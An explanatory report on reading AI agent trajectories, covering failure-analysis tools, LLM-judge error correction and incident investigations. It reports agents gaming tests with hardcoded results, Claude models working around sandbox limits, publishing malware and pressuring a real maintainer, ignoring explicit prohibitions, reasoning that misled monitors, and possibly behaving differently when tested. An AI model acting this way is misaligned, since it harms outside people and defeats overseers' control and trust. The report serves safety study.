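Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes*, rank errors by the probability that a task fails once the error has occurred. In the invented set of runs, 40 of the 50 runs with a renaming failed (80 per cent), compared with 260 of the other 950 (27 per cent). Renaming is therefore a strong warning sign, but even if it caused the whole difference, it would account for only about 26 (50 × (0.80 − 0.27)) of the 300 failures.

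Chang and colleagues' system, STRACE, uses these probabilities to choose which runs an optimizer should read. It writes a program that extracts each run's outcome and any error signals, groups the runs by error and by the order in which parts of the agent acted, and takes a few examples from each group. STRACE wouldn't detect the renaming by its probability of failure, because the chat server reported no error. When runs have no error signals, STRACE groups them only by outcome and by the order in which the parts acted.

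For each chosen run, STRACE follows the dependencies backwards from the visible error and rewrites the instructions of the part it identifies as the source. In a test with 200 cases, it selected 25 runs and traced 12 of the errors to an earlier part of the agent. On a benchmark of formal proofs about Rust programs, its prompts raised the success rate from 42.5 to 58.5 per cent, compared with 47.2 per cent for GEPA, the prompt optimizer discussed earlier.

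Choosing the runs seems to have mattered more than tracing the errors within them. In the ablation, removing the selection of runs lowered the success rate from 56 to 46 per cent and nearly tripled the cost, while removing the backward tracing lowered the rate to 54 per cent. The percentages suggest a test of 50 tasks, so the larger drop is only about five tasks.

### Tags for every action

Fixed rules and error signals find only what somebody has already defined. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a language model to tag everything the agent does according to Act-ONOMY, their catalogue of 10 broad actions, 46 narrower ones and 120 specific behaviours.

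In one failed attempt to repair Django, the tags revealed a sequence that might otherwise look like a normal ending. The agent wrote that it should test its changes, noted that it couldn't run a Django server, and submitted them anyway. Gao and colleagues then looked for this sequence in 32 runs and found it in 4 of 16 failures and 1 of 16 successes. This is weak evidence of a link with failure, since a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

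A broader measure, the share of tags that marked the agent as reflecting on its own work, gave a clearer result. In the last three turns, this share was 9.5 per cent in failed runs and 2.8 per cent in successful runs. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers drew 10,000 new sets of runs at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference for each set. The 95 per cent interval for the difference was 1.2 to 12.2 percentage points. They drew whole runs rather than individual tags because the 2,289 tags came from only 32 runs and tags within a run aren't independent.

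This interval doesn't account for tagging errors. The researchers report fairly good agreement between the tagging model and a human coder (a kappa of 0.74 for broad actions), but they measured it on sentences from research papers, which are usually much tidier than an agent's trajectory.

### What log inspection found on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, uses language models to summarise, cluster and search trajectories, but a human reader decides what the results mean. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs. They used Docent to check 1,634 of these runs, from three of the benchmarks, against written descriptions of particular behaviours.

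Some high scores were misleading. In eight runs on a web research benchmark, the agent found the correct answer in a published copy of the benchmark's data or in a paper. In science and programming tasks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

Agents with equal scores could also behave very differently. An agent that gives up and one that leaks a user's credit card number both score zero. In flight booking tasks, the researchers found agents paying with the wrong card.

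Some problems came from the instructions. The web research benchmark prohibited guessing, and some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, then withheld correct answers because they weren't sure they had enough evidence. The benchmark also required a blank answer when an agent found nothing, while the harness required an answer along with a marker that the agent had failed. Some agents therefore submitted an explanation of why they had no answer, which counted as wrong. A small edit to the prompt could fix either problem, but the scores alone didn't show what to edit.

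The most serious problem discovered was in a harness for airline customer service. Its prompt included examples from the benchmark, so the agents had seen some of the test in advance. Kapoor and colleagues found this only after paying for the runs, and had to discard the results.

Docent was checked by reading a sample of the runs it had flagged. This shows how many of the flags were right, but not how many cases Docent missed.

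### How a judge's mistakes distort prevalence

Suppose an error occurs in 1 per cent of runs. An LLM judge flags 80 per cent of the runs that contain it (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. In 10,000 runs, the expected counts are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with the error | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Runs without it | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

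The judge flags 5.75 per cent of the runs, nearly six times the true prevalence. Only 80 of the 575 flags, or 14 per cent, are right.

The same judge would underestimate how often a common error occurs. If the error occurred in half of all runs, the judge would flag 42.5 per cent of runs. If it occurred in 20 per cent of runs, the judge's false alarms and missed errors would cancel out, and the flag rate would happen to be correct.

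### Correcting the estimate with hand-labelled runs

If a person labels some of the runs, the developer can estimate the judge's sensitivity s and false alarm rate f. With a true prevalence of π, the share of runs that the judge flags is

flag rate = s × π + f × (1 − π)

and solving for π gives

π = (flag rate − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this is (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 1 per cent. Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to LLM judges.

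*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured an LLM judge's error rates on a different kind of task, in which GPT-5.4 judged whether points from two reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of the other 94. With these rates, a flag rate of 30 per cent corrects to a prevalence of 32 per cent, and a flag rate of 5 per cent corrects to 2.2 per cent. A flag rate of 3 per cent gives a slightly negative prevalence, because the judge would flag about that many pairs even if none were similar.

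The correction is therefore least dependable for rare errors. Suppose the developer in the first example labels 500 randomly chosen runs. The estimated false alarm rate then has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so the corrected prevalence has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is larger than the prevalence itself. Counting the errors in the 500 labelled runs, without using the judge, gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.45 points.

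A method called PPI++ starts from that hand count and uses the judge only to adjust it:

prevalence = share with the error in the labelled runs + λ × (flag rate in all runs − flag rate in the labelled runs)

The weight λ is larger when the judge agrees more closely with the human labels. Suppose 6 of the 500 labelled runs (1.2 per cent) contain the error, and the judge flags 6.6 per cent of those 500 but only 5.75 per cent of all runs. The labelled sample probably contains slightly too many errors, so the estimate should be lowered. For a judge this weak, the best λ is about 0.14, and the estimate becomes 1.2 − 0.14 × (6.6 − 5.75), or 1.1 per cent.

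For a rare and serious error, it may be better to read every flagged run. The 575 flagged runs contain 80 real cases, about 14 times the rate in a random sample. If the developer then reads 300 of the unflagged runs and finds no more cases, the error probably occurs in at most 1 per cent of all unflagged runs, which puts the overall prevalence between 0.8 and about 1.7 per cent.

A judge's error rates can also vary with the agent it evaluates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, s − f was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates could make the worse model appear better with high confidence.

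The same thing could happen when a developer compares two prompts. Suppose a new prompt leaves the error rate at 1 per cent but makes the agent give longer explanations, which raises the judge's false alarm rate from 5 to 7 per cent. The judge now flags 7.7 per cent of runs. Correcting that figure with the old rates gives 3.6 per cent, so the developer would conclude that the new prompt had more than tripled the error rate. To avoid this, the developer has to label runs from both versions by hand.

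## What developers find when they read runs from real use

Benchmark agents usually work in copies of websites and databases that researchers can reset. Agents in real use change things that belong to other people, but developers seldom publish what they find in their customers' runs. The most detailed reports cover tests and internal work in which agents reached real websites, sometimes by accident. These incident reports show that something happened, but not how often it happens. Some investigators then took measurements by running experiments on the same incidents.

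### Reading a hundred traces by hand

Most of the available material on ordinary runs is advice. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach developers how to evaluate AI products, recommend starting with about 100 varied traces (another word for trajectories). The developer writes free-form notes on what went wrong in each one, groups similar notes into categories, and stops when further traces add no new category. After that, they recommend a smaller weekly review that covers outliers, such as unusually long runs.

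Free notes don't depend on a list of expected errors, so they can record something as odd as the renamed account.

A developer who reads 100 traces still has about a 37 per cent chance of missing a pattern that occurs in 1 per cent of runs. The developer's notes can give a rough estimate of how often new categories will appear. If each trace goes into one category and four categories have only one trace each, the Good–Turing estimate, a standard formula for unseen categories, divides 4 by 100. That gives a 4 per cent chance that the next trace belongs to a category nobody has seen yet.

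The weekly review of outliers would probably have caught the renamed-account run because of its 81 turns of waiting, but not a short, successful run with the same renaming.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs (Willison, 2026). Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems.

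That search missed a fourth incident, which happened in January. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for runs with possible internet access, and the search overlooked a set of them, including the one with this incident. Staff found the missing runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR to review.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass kept 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding all four again is some evidence that the scan works, but a scan that missed half of all such cases would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time.

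Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less serious cases. It describes four kinds of action on real websites and servers:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form
- getting at data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching pages

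In most of these cases, Claude met a restriction in its environment and worked around it instead of stopping, so these errors look like decisions made during the run. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

Incidents often went unnoticed for months:

| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in a UK government test acted against outsiders | From 25 July | 28 July | Security staff noticed unusual data transfers |
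| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | July | Anthropic searched its past runs |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | Staff found runs that the search had missed |

A false tip that Claude submitted to a Philadelphia police website in July took about two months to detect and report, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The one quick discovery came from watching network traffic and didn't require reading a trajectory.

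### A prompt that contradicted the environment

Anthropic's four serious incidents all began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, the agent had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems the agent was allowed to attack.

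The three models Anthropic studied in depth responded differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped its attack when it realised the mistake. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and eventually published malicious software in a public repository, from which 15 outside systems installed it.

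The Mythos 5 run lasted 1,881 actions. The model reached the real internet at about action 30 and had settled on its plan by action 69, within the first 4 per cent of the run. It published the software at about action 1,400. The error began early, as in many failed benchmark runs, but here the agent had more than 1,300 actions to reverse it before the worst of the harm.

When Anthropic showed each tool result from the run by itself to separate copies of Mythos 5, they labelled 79 per cent of the results as likely to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly treated new evidence as real at only three points in its written reasoning, about 1 per cent of all actions. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because Anthropic asked the separate copies directly whether the results looked real, and nobody asked the working model.

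Anthropic therefore also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of answers soon after it chose its plan. That share fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and almost to zero after the harness first compacted the history, then rose to about 40 per cent after the second compaction. Compaction evidently changed what the model wrote about its situation, but not in a consistent direction.

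Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly described its targets as simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. It still thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the test environment had been isolated as intended. A developer assigning a single cause to these runs could reasonably choose the prompt, the environment or the model's decision.

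### Replaying a run with one thing changed

Replay can show which of these would have made a difference. Investigators restart the run at a chosen point, as in counterfactual replay, but they change something the model has read instead of correcting its step. They then sample many continuations from that point. Another model simulates the tool results, so the replays affect nothing outside the experiment.

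Anthropic first made the tool results look more clearly real. At action 67, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent. When Anthropic added a single line stating that the system was on the public internet, no replay continued by the original route, although in 22 per cent the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

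Anthropic also inserted a message from the user saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. How well this worked depended on how recently the model had read it:

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

An instruction can therefore remain in the input and still lose much of its effect within three turns. Anthropic attributes this to momentum from the model's own activity, which resembles self-conditioning. The turns in between presumably came from the original run, so they would have shown the model continuing without following the reminder. Replacing those turns with neutral text of the same length would help show whether the effect weakens because of what they contain or because the reminder is further back in the input.

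Replays also showed that the internal research model's good behaviour was not typical. In the original run, it stopped the attack after identifying its target as real, but in most replays it continued.

### Facts and prohibitions in the UK replays

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government organisation that tests AI models, had a similar incident, but it had turned internet access on deliberately, as was then its usual practice. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who refused the change.

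Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated that run by editing a compacted summary of its history from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. In separate copies, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

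With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added a section to the summary that explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

Järviniemi and colleagues emphasise those three replays, and an agent that ignores a direct prohibition 12 per cent of the time is clearly unsafe. (With only 25 replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 per cent.) But the prohibition also stopped most of the attacks, which 16 facts had failed to do. Anthropic's replays followed much the same pattern. Indirect evidence changed what the model wrote, while a blunt statement changed its actions. These results suggest writing limits as explicit rules, rather than relying on the agent to infer them from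 what it finds, and enforcing the most important ones outside the prompt.

However, a developer would normally put a rule in the system prompt or the user's message rather than in a summary, and the model might be more likely to follow it there. The summary in these replays was also contradictory, because the rest of it described an attack in progress.

Other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven in this experiment often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never attacked. The result depends partly on the wording of the question, since the gap was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Even so, asking an agent whether an action would be wrong is evidently a poor test of whether it will take the action.

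### One hundred other scenarios

A replay of one incident can't show whether the behaviour is peculiar to that incident. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore built 100 simulated security exercises, each with a history of failed attempts, and counted how often models tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise. They also recorded the main reason that each model gave in runs where it held back:

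| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
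| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The final count isn't enough to compare the models in the last two rows. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it couldn't find a workable route, so it might well attack where attacking is easier. Only its written reasoning reveals this difference, and that reasoning may not accurately describe why it stopped.

The low rates for newer Claude models are also hard to interpret. These models more often wrote that the exercise might be a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models may be better behaved, or just better at recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra poses the opposite problem, because it correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated and might act differently when they are real.

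### When the agent's reasoning misleads the reader

In these incidents, the agent's explanations in the trajectory were unreliable. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about the maintainer. In one, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, though a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the invalid arguments the researchers observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and that conclusion let the model continue.

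Arguments like these can mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested its monitors on its three main incidents, the ones that read the models' reasoning after the run caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's explanations led them to judge that its actions had no real consequences. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

Searching the reasoning for signs of concern wouldn't work well either. In the replays of the UK incident, models explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. A monitor that looked only for such remarks would miss the rest. Checking the destination of each network connection against a list of permitted systems doesn't depend on the agent's account, but it does require someone to write the list.

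### How common are such actions?

The published counts give wildly different rates:

| Search | Runs with an incident | Runs or transcripts covered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first search | 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, wider search | 7 | about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| UK AISI, all models | 10 | 122 | 1 in 12 |
| UK AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |

The figures for Mythos 5 alone come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

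None of these figures shows how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Many of the 481 million transcripts come from runs in which the agent couldn't have reached the internet, and including them makes the behaviour look extremely rare. The UK runs make it look routine because they combined open internet access, a difficult hacking task and disabled safeguards. A more useful denominator would be the number of runs in which an agent could get around a restriction and had some reason to try. Nobody has published that number for agents in ordinary use.

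Error rates also depend on whether developers count runs, actions or model responses. The 10 affected UK runs contained 19 instances of unsanctioned action, according to the technical report that Willison quotes. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card (the document that accompanies a new model), says Anthropic's monitoring found Claude Mythos Preview getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions, or individual model responses. A long run may include 100 completions, so if the cases were spread evenly, a rate of 0.01 per cent would affect about 1 per cent of such runs. The figure also includes only the cases that the monitoring caught.

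Anthropic's October report gives no rate for the less serious cases. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that it omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected. The review was also still under way, with a much larger set of transcripts left to scan.

Companies that search their transcripts for incidents and publish what they find will appear to have more incidents than companies that do neither. After its incident, UK AISI searched about 40,000 old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. An organisation that kept no transcripts couldn't do this, and would have nothing to report unless an outsider noticed a problem, as happened when the operator of one of the link-shortening services contacted Anthropic about Claude's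 use of it.

A search also finds mainly the problems its designers thought to look for. Anthropic first searched for break-ins like OpenAI's and only later for milder workarounds, so its first results included none of the milder cases. Its pre-release tests had likewise never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope, so they gave no warning of how Mythos 5 would behave in one.
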